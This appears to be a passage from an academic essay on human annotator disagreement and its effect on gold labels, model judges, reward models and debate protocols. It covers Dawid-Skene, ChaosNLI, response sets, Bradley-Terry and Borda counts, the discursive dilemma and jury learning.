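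We could work out the probable class of each item from the answers if we knew the matrices, but we need the classes to count each rater's errors and fill in the matrices. Dawid and Skene therefore start from a rough guess and alternate between estimating the classes and estimating the matrices until the estimates stop changing.

1. Estimate the classes, using the current matrices.
2. Estimate the matrices, by counting how often each rater gave each answer for each class and weighting every item by the probabilities from step 1.

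In symbols, step 1 is

Pr(*c* | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) ∝ *p*(*c*) × *e*₁(*y*₁, *c*) × … × *e*ₙ(*y*ₙ, *c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the share of items in class *c*, and *e*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ, *c*) is the probability that rater *i* answers *y*ᵢ when the true class is *c*. Multiplying the terms assumes that raters make their mistakes independently.

The method improves on a majority vote when some raters are careless, because two reliable raters can outweigh three unreliable ones. It identifies the reliable raters without an answer key. Toloka, a data-labelling company, still documents the method as part of its software.

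Suppose five annotators are asked whether Joe caused his son's injury. Three consider only whether his delay made a difference and say yes, while two consider whether he was responsible and say no. None of them has made a mistake. Now assume each annotator has an accuracy of 0.8 and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The probability of these five answers is 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.02048 if the truth is yes, and 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.00512 if it is no. The first number is four times the second, so the probability of yes is 0.8.

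Re-estimating the accuracies makes this worse. Suppose the dataset has 100 questions. All five raters agree on 50 clear ones. The other 50 can be read in the same two ways, and the raters split three to two on them. We give each rater a single accuracy instead of a full matrix to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Accuracy of the three who say yes | Accuracy of the two who say no | Probability of yes on a split question |
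|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After one re-estimate | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.997 |
| After two | 0.998 | 0.501 | more than 0.9999 |

The two raters in the minority answered every clear question correctly and applied a legitimate reading consistently to the rest, but the model now estimates their reliability as no better than chance. If the researchers had recruited three people with the second reading and two with the first, the gold label would have been "no", with the same near-certainty. The independence assumption fails here because people who share a reading give the same answer for a common reason. The data therefore contain false determinacy before any debate begins.

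In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) found the same problem in simulations, where they knew every annotator's real opinion. They created 150 annotators, put about 80 per cent in one group and the rest in another, and varied how often the groups disagreed on 500 two-option items. Standard methods, including majority voting and Dawid and Skene's model, kept recovering the majority's opinion but got the minority's wrong more often as divisive items became more common. Estimates of annotators' competence from MACE, a later model of the same type, had a correlation of only 0.58 with the truth, compared with 0.81 for the team's own model, which allows one true answer per group. The simulation suits the team's model because it assumes that each group has exactly one answer and gives the model each annotator's group, but the older methods' failure doesn't depend on this advantage.

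### Splits that more labels don't remove

Researchers have no record of real annotators' true opinions, so they have had to test the noise theory indirectly. Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which people read one sentence, assume it is true, and decide whether a second sentence is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, showed 500 pairs of sentences from five datasets to 50 people each. Raters moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, instead of choosing a label. After the researchers removed unreliable workers and pairs with too few ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. If disagreement is noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve, wide for a hard pair and narrow for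 an easy one. If people understand the pair in two ways, the ratings should have two peaks. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both kinds of curve to some of the ratings and checked how well each predicted ten ratings they had held back.

For 20 per cent of the pairs, the fitted curve had a second peak with more than a fifth of the weight. Allowing extra peaks seldom made the predictions worse. Raters disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Most pairs had only one peak, so a single label would have summarized them fairly.

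In a smaller experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts take more effort to rate, which could explain some of the increase. But fatigue should only spread the ratings around a single peak, and allowing extra peaks when modelling the ratings also helped about twice as much for sentences as for words. The researchers suggest that people share default interpretations of single words but differ when they have to work out what a speaker means. So giving a judge more background on an underspecified question may not help unless it makes clear which reading the asker intended.

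In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items, using the usual label set. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, draws on three older ones. From two of these, they chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, and the new majority differed from the old one in 25 and 32 per cent of cases. Those changed items make up only 4 and 5 per cent of the full sets they came from. The third dataset had a single original label per item, and the new majority differed from it in 11 per cent of cases.

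Three-to-two splits among five annotators turned out to reflect quite different levels of disagreement. In one example, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and three of the five annotators said it follows that she is listening to music. Of 100 new annotators, 93 chose neutral, so the earlier majority was mostly an accident of asking only five people. In another example, five annotators split three to two over whether someone gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise is "falling to safety", and 100 new answers split 50–50.

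Carelessness probably doesn't explain such splits. For the items just described, about 40 per cent of applicants failed an entry test of five easy items, and the team mixed more easy items into the work to catch inattentive workers. The proportions were also reproducible. When a new group labelled 200 items from each source, its answers were only 0.04 to 0.07 away from the first group's on a scale where 0 means identical. The best language models of the time were more than 0.2 away.

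A 50–50 split among 100 annotators can come from two groups with firm, opposing views or from 100 people who were each torn. Nie and colleagues told uncertain annotators to pick the best category anyway, and a forced choice like this makes the two cases look the same. Forced choices can also add noise. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports that this happened in pilot studies where people had to rank two reasonable replies.

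In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed "label variation" as a common name for these findings. The term covers plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to errors, which have causes such as a lapse of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the two views can't both hold. A single gold label makes sense for whether an image contains a bird, but often not for whether a comment is toxic, or whether the reply "I'm just mad at my agent" to the question "Everything ok?" means yes or no.

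The causes of annotator variation that Plank identifies include ambiguous items, several correct options, genuine disagreement and the annotator's own uncertainty. Uncertainty can arise even when a question has a determinate answer, which a careful annotator may still get wrong.

Differences between annotators can be systematic without being legitimate. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a framework for analysing labels, separates the difficulty of items from the leanings of individual annotators and from the tendency of certain pairs to side with each other. Its case study attributes disagreement mainly to the latter two, which is hard to reconcile with independent errors. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that much of the variation comes from how particular individuals respond to particular items, and that characteristics such as age or gender explain less by themselves. Such patterns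 rule out random noise, but they do not show that the differences are legitimate, since a miscalibrated scale is also consistent. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) identified ten sources of disagreement, including the meaning of the sentences, annotators' biases and artefacts of the task.

### Telling mistakes from variation

The simplest check is to ask the same person again later. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends this as a measure of how stable labels are, and its review of the field found that language researchers rarely report it. If an annotator gives a different answer the second time, the first may have been a slip. But neither a changed answer nor a repeated one is conclusive. Someone who misunderstood the guidelines will probably make the same mistake twice, and someone judging a borderline case may reasonably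 change their answer.

Written reasons are more informative. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 items from ChaosNLI. They could give an item more than one label and wrote a sentence to explain each, which produced 1,933 labels with reasons. At least a month later, the same four people read all of these without names attached, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label on an item as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still endorsed their own reason.

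One item says that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece. Four annotators had to decide whether it follows that preprints can cost as much as $5. One said yes, with the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but all four later rejected this. Two chose neutral because the text gives no upper limit, and all four accepted that. The fourth chose contradiction because the text says cents, not dollars. This annotator later withdrew the answer, but two of the other three accepted it. Contradiction therefore counts as an error if annotators judge their own answers, but as a legitimate variation if their peers judge them.

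Annotators stood by 88.6 per cent of their own labels, and at least two of the three peers accepted 82.8 per cent. Mistakes were common, since someone withdrew at least one of their own contributions on 37.6 per cent of the items. Variation also remained after the check. Counting each label once per item, the 500 items had 878 labels before the check, 749 after annotators removed their own errors, and 642 if peers decided which labels to keep.

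These checks have different weaknesses. An annotator who reads other people's reasons for a different answer may recognise a mistake or simply defer to them, as a judge may defer to the better debater. Peers have less reason to defer, but a vote among them can reject a minority reading, as a vote on labels can. Of the 153 neutral labels that failed at least one check, 92 failed only because peers objected. Peer review is still more lenient than a majority vote on labels, because reviewers can accept a reason as sensible even if they don't share it.

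The four annotators also had different habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that one chose neutral most often and another chose contradiction most often. Any two of them agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 to 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. We can't tell from the labels alone whether the annotator who favored neutral was cautious or understood the sentences differently.

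Annotators' reasons might show why they disagree. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted annotators' explanations into categories of reasoning and found that two people whose reasoning fell into the same category were highly likely to choose the same label. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to begin with how people approach an item. A judge might learn more by asking each debater how they understood the question than by asking for another round of arguments.

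### The case for a single label

There are good reasons to keep a single gold label. Some raters are careless, as the failed entry tests show, and a dataset that preserves every answer also preserves their mistakes. Even raters who are trying may disagree about a question that has an answer. In *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), crowd workers disagreed about what followed from sentences like "she began the book", where the reader has to supply a missing verb such as "reading". The paper rejects using their disagreement as data, because typically only one label is correct.

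Unclear guidelines also cause avoidable disagreement. If one moderator counts quoting an insult as toxic and another doesn't, a sentence in the instructions would resolve the difference. A training run also needs a usable target, because a reward has to be a number and a program is either put into use or not.

Some raters are careless, which is a reason to check their work, but the check doesn't have to treat the majority as correct on every item. Nie and colleagues tested their workers on items where more than 95 per cent of people agreed, so workers could dissent on the difficult items without being penalised. The QuALITY bonus, by contrast, rewarded matching the majority on every question.

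Guidelines help most when they explain the question's intended meaning. When they settle a vague or contested term, they stipulate its meaning, so later agreement mainly shows that annotators can follow instructions. Hart's objection to fixing legal definitions in advance also applies here.

The need for a target is the strongest of these reasons, but it justifies only choosing a label, not claiming that the label is true. Plank distinguishes methods that resolve variation, by voting or dropping disputed items, from methods that train on the differing answers. A team that needs one label can choose one and publish the individual answers beside it, so that people with other purposes can choose differently.

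### Whose labels

The gold label also depends on who assigns it. Jha's *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared ordinary crowdworkers with screened experts on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between the outputs of six models. Two people from each group labelled every comparison. On 2,885 of them, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, but the groups still gave different labels in 23.6 per cent of these cases and named opposite winners in 9.2 per cent. On 246 similar items from another dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and outside experts named opposite winners in 8.5 per cent of cases.

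Some of this would happen even with two pairs of people from the same group, since two raters sometimes agree by chance. That is a real possibility here because the experts in MultiPref disagreed with each other on half of all comparisons. The figures therefore don't measure the effect of expertise alone, but they show how easily a different choice of annotators can change a gold label that looks unanimous.

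None of this changed the ranking of the six models in either dataset, because most of the differences cancelled out. Jha calculates that this was partly luck. With ten models of similar spread, switching groups would have an 86 per cent chance of changing at least one model's rank, and with twenty a change would be almost certain. Even a stable ranking would do little to reassure overseers, because training may reward a model for its answer to each question, and errors on individual questions don't cancel out for the person who asked.

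All three open-weight models that Jha tested as judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The order in which the models saw the two outputs mattered more, since reversing it reversed their preference on 24 to 45 per cent of items. A judge's reported rate of agreement with humans is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which humans. The experts' label is probably better for deciding which output is factually correct, but the question of which output people prefer is underspecified unless it identifies the people.

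### How pooled labels flatter model judges

Researchers often validate a model judge by how well it agrees with a pooled label, such as the median of several people's ratings. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) show how this can make a model look better than a human. They re-examined ratings of 1,163 summaries of code, 400 messages describing changes to code, and 124 code snippets. Raters often disagreed. For example, the highest and lowest of six human ratings were at least two points apart on a five-point scale for 45 to 50 per cent of the messages, depending on the criterion.

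On the disputed messages, GPT-4's ratings of how well a message explained the reason for a change agreed with the pooled label at 0.63, while human raters agreed with one another at only 0.40 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This comparison favors GPT-4, because the pooled label is the median of six ratings, which is steadier than any one person's rating and therefore easier to match. He and colleagues left out each rater in turn and compared that person with the median of the other five. The humans then scored 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

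Selecting disputed items also favours the model. On the code summaries where all three raters gave different adequacy scores, GPT-4-turbo's agreement was 0.41 to 0.45 and the humans' was about zero, even with the fairer comparison. The humans' agreement had to be low because the selection required them to disagree, while the model's ratings played no part in it. To test a human in the model's place, the researchers set one rater aside, selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and measured how well the third agreed with them. That rater appeared to lead by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, more than GPT-4-turbo's leads of 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

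Newer models did not consistently do better. Across all 400 messages, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 to 0.64 on explaining the reason for a change, compared with 0.78 for a left-out human. For anyone who needs a single score, He and colleagues propose one that gives less weight to items on which people disagree. An item rated 1, 3 and 5 may get no weight, because its raters differ from one another more than random ratings would differ from theirs. This is fairer to judges, but it removes 4 to 34 per cent of the items, the ones most likely to be open questions. The team recommends reporting results for contested items separately and continuing to have people review them.

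Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, also leave out one person at a time, to decide whether a model can replace human annotators. They compare how well the model and the absent person agree with the other annotators, and make an allowance for the model being cheaper. A model passes if it wins at least half of these comparisons. At least one model passed on nine of their ten datasets. This is a more favourable result than He and colleagues', though the tasks differ and the allowance makes passing easier.

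Agreement with other raters is a reasonable standard if their answers centre on the truth. It works badly for the question about Joe, where three people said yes and two said no. The test leaves out each rater in turn and compares how many of the other four agree with the model and how many agree with that rater. A model that says yes ties with each rater who said yes, because the other four are evenly divided. It beats each rater who said no, because it agrees with three of the other four and that rater agrees with only one. A model that says the answer depends on what "cause" means would agree with nobody and lose to all five.

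## Combining judgments that differ

The three-to-two vote on whether Joe caused his son's injury lost information before anyone counted the votes, because each annotator had to give a single answer. An annotator who found both answers defensible left the same record as one who found only one defensible. Developers also combine judgments by fitting a reward model to many people's preferences, or by settling a large question through votes on smaller ones. Both methods also lose information, but not the same information as the vote on Joe.

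### Forced choice

A forced choice requires a rater to pick exactly one option, even if several seem acceptable. A response set instead lists every option the rater considers acceptable. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets (only Yes, only No, or both), but a forced choice allows only two answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) models how raters who would have answered "both" respond when they must pick one.

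They start from a rater's stable response set, the options that the rater would consistently endorse when working carefully. The rater may report a different set by mistake, for example by overlooking an option. If the reported set contains more than one option, the rater then has to choose between them. In symbols,

*O* = *F*(*Eθ*)

where *θ* lists the share of raters with each stable response set, and *E* is a table of how likely errors are to turn one response set into another. *F* is a table of how likely a rater is to pick each option from each response set, and *O* lists the share of raters who end up picking each option. The model assumes that *E* and *F* are the same for every rater, which is a simplification.

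Suppose 100 people decide whether a comment is toxic, and nobody makes an error. Twenty accept only Yes, 20 accept only No, and 60 accept both. The result depends on which answer those 60 give when they have to choose one.

| Response set | Raters | Picks of Yes if the undecided choose Yes nine times in ten | Picks of Yes if they choose No nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Yes | 20 | 20 | 20 |
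| Only No | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 26 |

The same opinions give the gold label "toxic" in one case and "not toxic" in the other, each with a comfortable majority. What sways the 60 who are undecided may have little to do with the comment. For example, the guidelines might say to flag anything doubtful, or Yes might be the first button on the screen.

If ten of the 60 in the example overlook No and report only Yes, the total for Yes rises from 74 to 75 in the first case and from 26 to 35 in the second, and neither label changes. Careful raters and attention checks are useful, but they don't remove the effect of the forced choice.

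When raters must choose Yes or No, hiring more of them doesn't show how many find both answers reasonable. If 74 per cent choose Yes, it may be that 74 in every 100 raters accept only Yes and 26 accept only No, or that some accept both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no errors, forced choices reveal their response sets (the answers each rater finds reasonable) only if every possible response set has its own option. A yes-or-no task meets this condition if it adds a third option, Maybe, and raters must choose it whenever they find both answers reasonable. The instruction is also necessary, because some raters would otherwise choose Maybe to say that they didn't know.

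Response sets would show whether the 50–50 split in ChaosNLI over "falling to safety" came from two groups with firm, opposing views or from people who were each torn between the two answers. But they don't explain why a rater finds both options acceptable. A rater might accept both because a comment is a borderline case of toxicity, or because it could be read as either a joke or a threat. More context would help only in the second case.

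### Picking the wrong judge

Forced choices can also lead a developer to prefer the worse of two model judges. Suppose the developer uses the 74 per cent majority for Yes as the gold label. Over many runs, Judge A reports the three response sets in the same proportions as the 100 people, but it usually picks No when it finds both options acceptable. Its most common forced choice is therefore No, which the developer counts as wrong. Judge B never accepts No, so the developer counts it as right. Comparing response sets instead shows that Judge A is better. Eighty per cent of the people accept Yes and 80 per cent accept No. Judge A matches both figures, while Judge B is badly wrong about the second.

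*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares measures of agreement for selecting a judge, using nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks on properties such as relevance, fluency and factual consistency. It then tests how well the selected judges decide which outputs to block and estimate how common a property is among a system's outputs. Judges selected by standard forced-choice agreement performed as much as 31 per cent worse than judges selected using response sets.

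That figure is an upper end, and it depends on an assumption about how the human raters would have responded. The existing datasets held only forced choices, so the researchers didn't know what response sets the raters would have given. They let *β* be the probability that a rater who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and repeated the analysis for a range of values. In the example above, *β* is 6/26, or 23 per cent, when the undecided lean towards Yes, and 54/74, or 73 per cent, when they lean towards No. The researchers could estimate *β* for model judges by asking them for both forced choices and response sets. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models rating the fluency of summaries.

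Forced-choice agreement can mislead even if no human rater would accept both options. Guerdan and colleagues assumed this in one analysis of the fluency task, so *β* was zero for humans but not for the models. A common measure of forced-choice agreement still selected GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although GPT-3.5 Turbo's error in estimating the share of fluent summaries was 28 percentage points larger. These are old models, but a stronger model must also choose one option when two seem acceptable, and it may not choose as people do.

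The remedy requires fairly little extra data. In a simulation where only 100 ratings had both formats, the researchers used those ratings to estimate how people choose and selected judges almost as well as with complete response sets. However, response sets require more thought from raters, which may make each rating more expensive.

Using response sets also requires choosing a cut-off. In the toxicity example, a filter that blocks a comment if at least half the raters accept "toxic" would block this one, but a filter that allows a comment if at least half accept "not toxic" would allow it. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cut-off as a policy decision, which seems right. It is better to make that decision openly than to let it depend on which label raters pick when torn.

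### Averaging preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model usually learns to score responses from annotators' choices between pairs. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = *e*^*u*(*a*) / (*e*^*u*(*a*) + *e*^*u*(*b*))

where *u*(*a*) and *u*(*b*) are the scores. Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 1 means 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 means 95 per cent. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. On this model a 60–40 split is a sign that two responses are close in quality. It could equally come from 60 people who firmly prefer one response and 40 who firmly prefer the other.

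Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is the obvious example. The annotator's instructions can be another, if a developer merges data from two projects. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response is preferred to another. The name comes from a voting rule that awards candidates points by their place on each ballot.

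Borda counts can produce a different winner from majority voting. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response beats each of the others.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

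The reward model gives B the highest score, though 60 per cent of the annotators think A is the best of the three responses. There is a case for B, because no annotator ranks it last. But B leads only because the data include C, which every annotator thinks is worse than B. If the developer leaves C out, A wins by 60 to 40. The order of two responses can therefore depend on which others are in the comparison.

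Annotators who understand how their judgments are combined can exploit the method. If A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 per cent and A ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is well known for giving voters an incentive to misreport, and that reward models inherit this problem.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose, for illustration, that reading about the grant leaves each of the richer 80 per cent one unit worse off and each of the poorer 20 per cent 20 units better off. The average effect is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, so the chatbot should mention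 the grant. But 80 per cent of the comparisons go against mentioning it, so a Bradley-Terry model scores the response that mentions it about 1.4 lower than the one that doesn't. The difference would be the same if each poorer student gained 2,000 units.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from comparisons will, in some cases, rank responses differently than their average benefit would, however much data it has. They also find that the ordinary method gets the order right if, roughly, people's differences behave like random noise of the same kind for every response. Dawid and Skene's older approach relies on a version of the same assumption, which is most plausible for determinate questions. Giving more weight to strong feelings is not always an improvement, because a few people with extreme preferences could then decide the outcome.

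If developers train a model to judge debates, and the training data include many people's verdicts but not what those people value, the model will learn an average of the verdicts. It may then give a firm answer to a contested question when that answer matches only the larger group's view.

The paper's partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each response instead of a single number. The researchers tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model wasn't given the criterion used for each comparison. In one version of the method, the responses accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on only the helpfulness data, and 77 per cent with only the harmlessness data. With the combined data, the figure fell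 to 53 per cent, which correctly indicated that relevant information was missing.

The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of the prompts. A model that predicted a spread of scores for each answer preferred the harmful one for 32 per cent when answers were ranked by the middle of the spread, but for only 13 per cent when they were ranked by the bottom. Ranking by the bottom was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary model on harmless requests.

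Ranking answers by the low end of the spread of judgments nearly gives objectors a veto. This makes sense when the objection is that an answer is dangerous. It is harder to justify for a question about values, where every answer may draw strong objections.

### Firm rewards for split opinions

Splits of this kind are common in preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual annotations from MultiPref, the dataset in which Jha compared crowdworkers with experts, and from HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the team set aside pairs where every preference was slight. In 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least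 one annotator who significantly preferred it.

The team read samples of these cases to find out why. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38 per cent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. When one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response discussed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Underspecified prompts accounted for about a fifth of cases in both datasets. When a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), one response introduced itself as a server and the other showed a command prompt. Errors in the responses contributed to 14 per cent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The disagreements were therefore mostly reasonable, but many concerned presentation, so the totals don't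 measure how often people dispute the substance of an answer.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones. A good reward model would give the two responses in a disputed pair similar scores, and the preferred response in an agreed pair a clearly higher score. They measured this with AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair ranks as more disputed than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the gap between the two responses' scores did not help identify disagreement.

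When the researchers trained the Bradley-Terry model on every annotator's label instead of the usual majority vote, it was no better at identifying disputed pairs. The model became less confident overall, but not particularly on disputed pairs. On MultiPref, its average probability for the preferred response in agreed pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.67, and its AUROC went from 0.46 to 0.44. Models that predicted a distribution of scores did better, reaching AUROCs of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, and the best of them picked the preferred response about as often as ordinary reward models did. But a model with an AUROC of 0.65 will still miss many disputed pairs.

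Language models that compare responses directly showed the same tendency. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which a model judge named a winner when it was free to declare a tie.

| Human annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1 | 64.6 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6 | 51.9 |
| Disagreed | 73.8 | 57.3 |
| Disagreed strongly | 76.0 | 65.0 |

The judge could recognise many of the pairs that people considered equal, but it was no more hesitant about pairs that strongly divided people than about pairs on which they agreed. Two responses that each have firm supporters differ in ways that two equally good responses do not, so a judge that looks only for a difference in quality will find many reasons to choose one over the other.

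For underspecified prompts, a model judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that answered several interpretations and 6.94 to responses that asked the user what they meant, though both approaches are reasonable. On a benchmark of real user requests, Zhang and colleagues found six underspecified prompts where one model had asked for clarification, and that model lost five times. Six cases are weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with the scores, and a model trained on such verdicts would learn not to ask for clarification.

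Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive items from general benchmarks so that a model doesn't lose marks for a defensible policy. This is fair to the model, but it leaves judges untested on divisive items, as did filtering the story questions in the debate experiments.

### Votes on linked claims

Debate often breaks a question into smaller claims. Majority opinions on those claims and on the original question may then be inconsistent, even if each person's opinions are consistent. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma, and lawyers call it the doctrinal paradox.

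Suppose three judges have to decide whether Hart's rule against vehicles in the park bans a child's electric toy car. They agree that the car is banned if and only if it is a vehicle (P) and the rule makes no exception for children's play (Q).

| | P: it is a vehicle | Q: there is no exception for play | P and Q: it is banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
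| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on the claims, P and Q both pass by two to one, so the car is banned. If they vote on the conclusion, the car is allowed by two to one. None of the judges has reasoned badly. Majorities hold that P is true, that Q is true and that "P and Q" is false. These opinions are inconsistent, and no individual judge holds all three.

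Suppose that Alice argues in a debate that the car is banned, and Bob argues that it isn't. Alice supports her answer with P and Q. Bob has to choose which one to dispute, and the debate then narrows to that claim. A majority of the judges sides with Alice on each claim, so she wins whichever one he picks, even though most of the judges reject her answer. Arguing better wouldn't help Bob, because the judges have already heard everything relevant and their opinions are settled.

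The problem also arises with a single judge. Suppose one of the three judges is drawn at random for each debate. Alice wins two-thirds of the time if the debate narrows to P or to Q, but only one-third of the time if the judge answers the original question directly. A model judge that has learned to predict the majority view on each small claim would rule for Alice every time.

As an argument gets longer, each claim can have more support even though no judge accepts the conclusion. If there are five claims and a different fifth of the judges rejects each one, every claim has 80 per cent support, but nobody accepts the conclusion. With 100 claims, each could have 99 per cent support. In a debate designed to handle very long arguments, the judges would check one step and almost all accept it, and the debate would return a conclusion that none of them believes.

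Voting on each claim separately can still be more accurate than voting on the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion holds exactly when P and Q are both true, P and Q are matters of fact, and each of three judges is right about each claim 80 per cent of the time, independently. If both claims are true, majority votes on the two claims give the correct conclusion about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a vote on the conclusion. If only one claim is true, voting on the conclusion is slightly better, at 93 per cent against 91. So when judges differ because of mistakes, splitting the question can cancel some of those mistakes, and the benefit may outweigh the occasional loss.

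When claims are contested, there are no mistakes for a vote to cancel out. Judges 2 and 3 would both allow the car and let the child play, for different reasons, but voting on each claim separately produces a ban. A protocol could guard against this by also asking each judge the original question at the end. If most judges accept every step but reject the conclusion, the protocol should report the conflict instead of adopting whichever result its procedure produces. This check is less useful on the hardest questions, which are decomposed because judges can't form a view of the whole.

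Whoever divides a question into parts has some power over the answer. If Alice had presented the ban as a single claim about what the rule's authors would have wanted, she might have lost. In a debate, the debaters choose how to divide the question, and they have an incentive to look for a division that helps them win.

### Choosing whose judgments count

The result of a majority vote depends on who votes, so one response is to choose the voters deliberately. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) applies this to moderating online comments. In toxicity datasets, on average over a third of annotators disagree with a decision that a comment is toxic, even after researchers allow for careless answers. Developers usually train a model to follow the majority of whoever labelled the data, without having to acknowledge that this is a choice.

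Jury learning makes the choice explicit.

1. A model learns from the dataset to predict how each individual annotator would rate a new comment.
2. The person deploying the system specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, with a certain number of seats for each ethnic group.
3. The system fills the seats at random with annotators who fit the description, and predicts each one's rating.
4. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and combines the results into a verdict.

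The user can see how each simulated juror voted and how many juries would have ruled differently. Because the system models individuals, it doesn't assume that all women or all conservatives think alike. This matters if, as *Who and What?* suggests, characteristics such as age and gender explain relatively little of the variation by themselves.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Compared with the panel implied by a large existing dataset, their juries gave 2.9 times as much representation to non-white people and 31.5 times as much to non-binary people, who are rare in such datasets. The new juries changed the verdict on 14 per cent of comments. Their system predicted an individual juror's rating with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everyone. It also predicted the ordinary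 pooled label better, with an error of 0.27 points compared with 0.41.

The prediction errors show that the method captures individual opinions better than a single pooled model does. The 14 per cent figure shows only that the choice of panel affects the verdicts. It can't show that the new verdicts are better, because "better" would have to mean closer to what some group of people thinks, and the dispute is about which group to choose.

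A jury's composition can change its verdict. Suppose that 70 per cent of the people a comment targets call it toxic, along with 40 per cent of everyone else, and that a majority vote removes the comment. If the targeted group holds half the seats, 55 per cent of jurors call the comment toxic and it is removed. If the group holds a quarter of the seats, the figure is 47.5 per cent and the comment stays up. A weighted panel, which keeps the same people but counts some votes more heavily, raises the same problem because somebody has to set the weights.

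When a question has a determinate answer, judges who have been right more often on questions with known answers should get more weight, and developers can check whether the weights improve accuracy. On a contested question, setting weights means taking a view on whose opinions ought to matter, and people who disagree about the question will often disagree about that too. Those who think a comment is harmless banter may also think its targets are too close to the matter to judge it, while others think only its targets are entitled to judge it. Having a second panel choose the first doesn't resolve this disagreement, because someone would have to choose the second panel.

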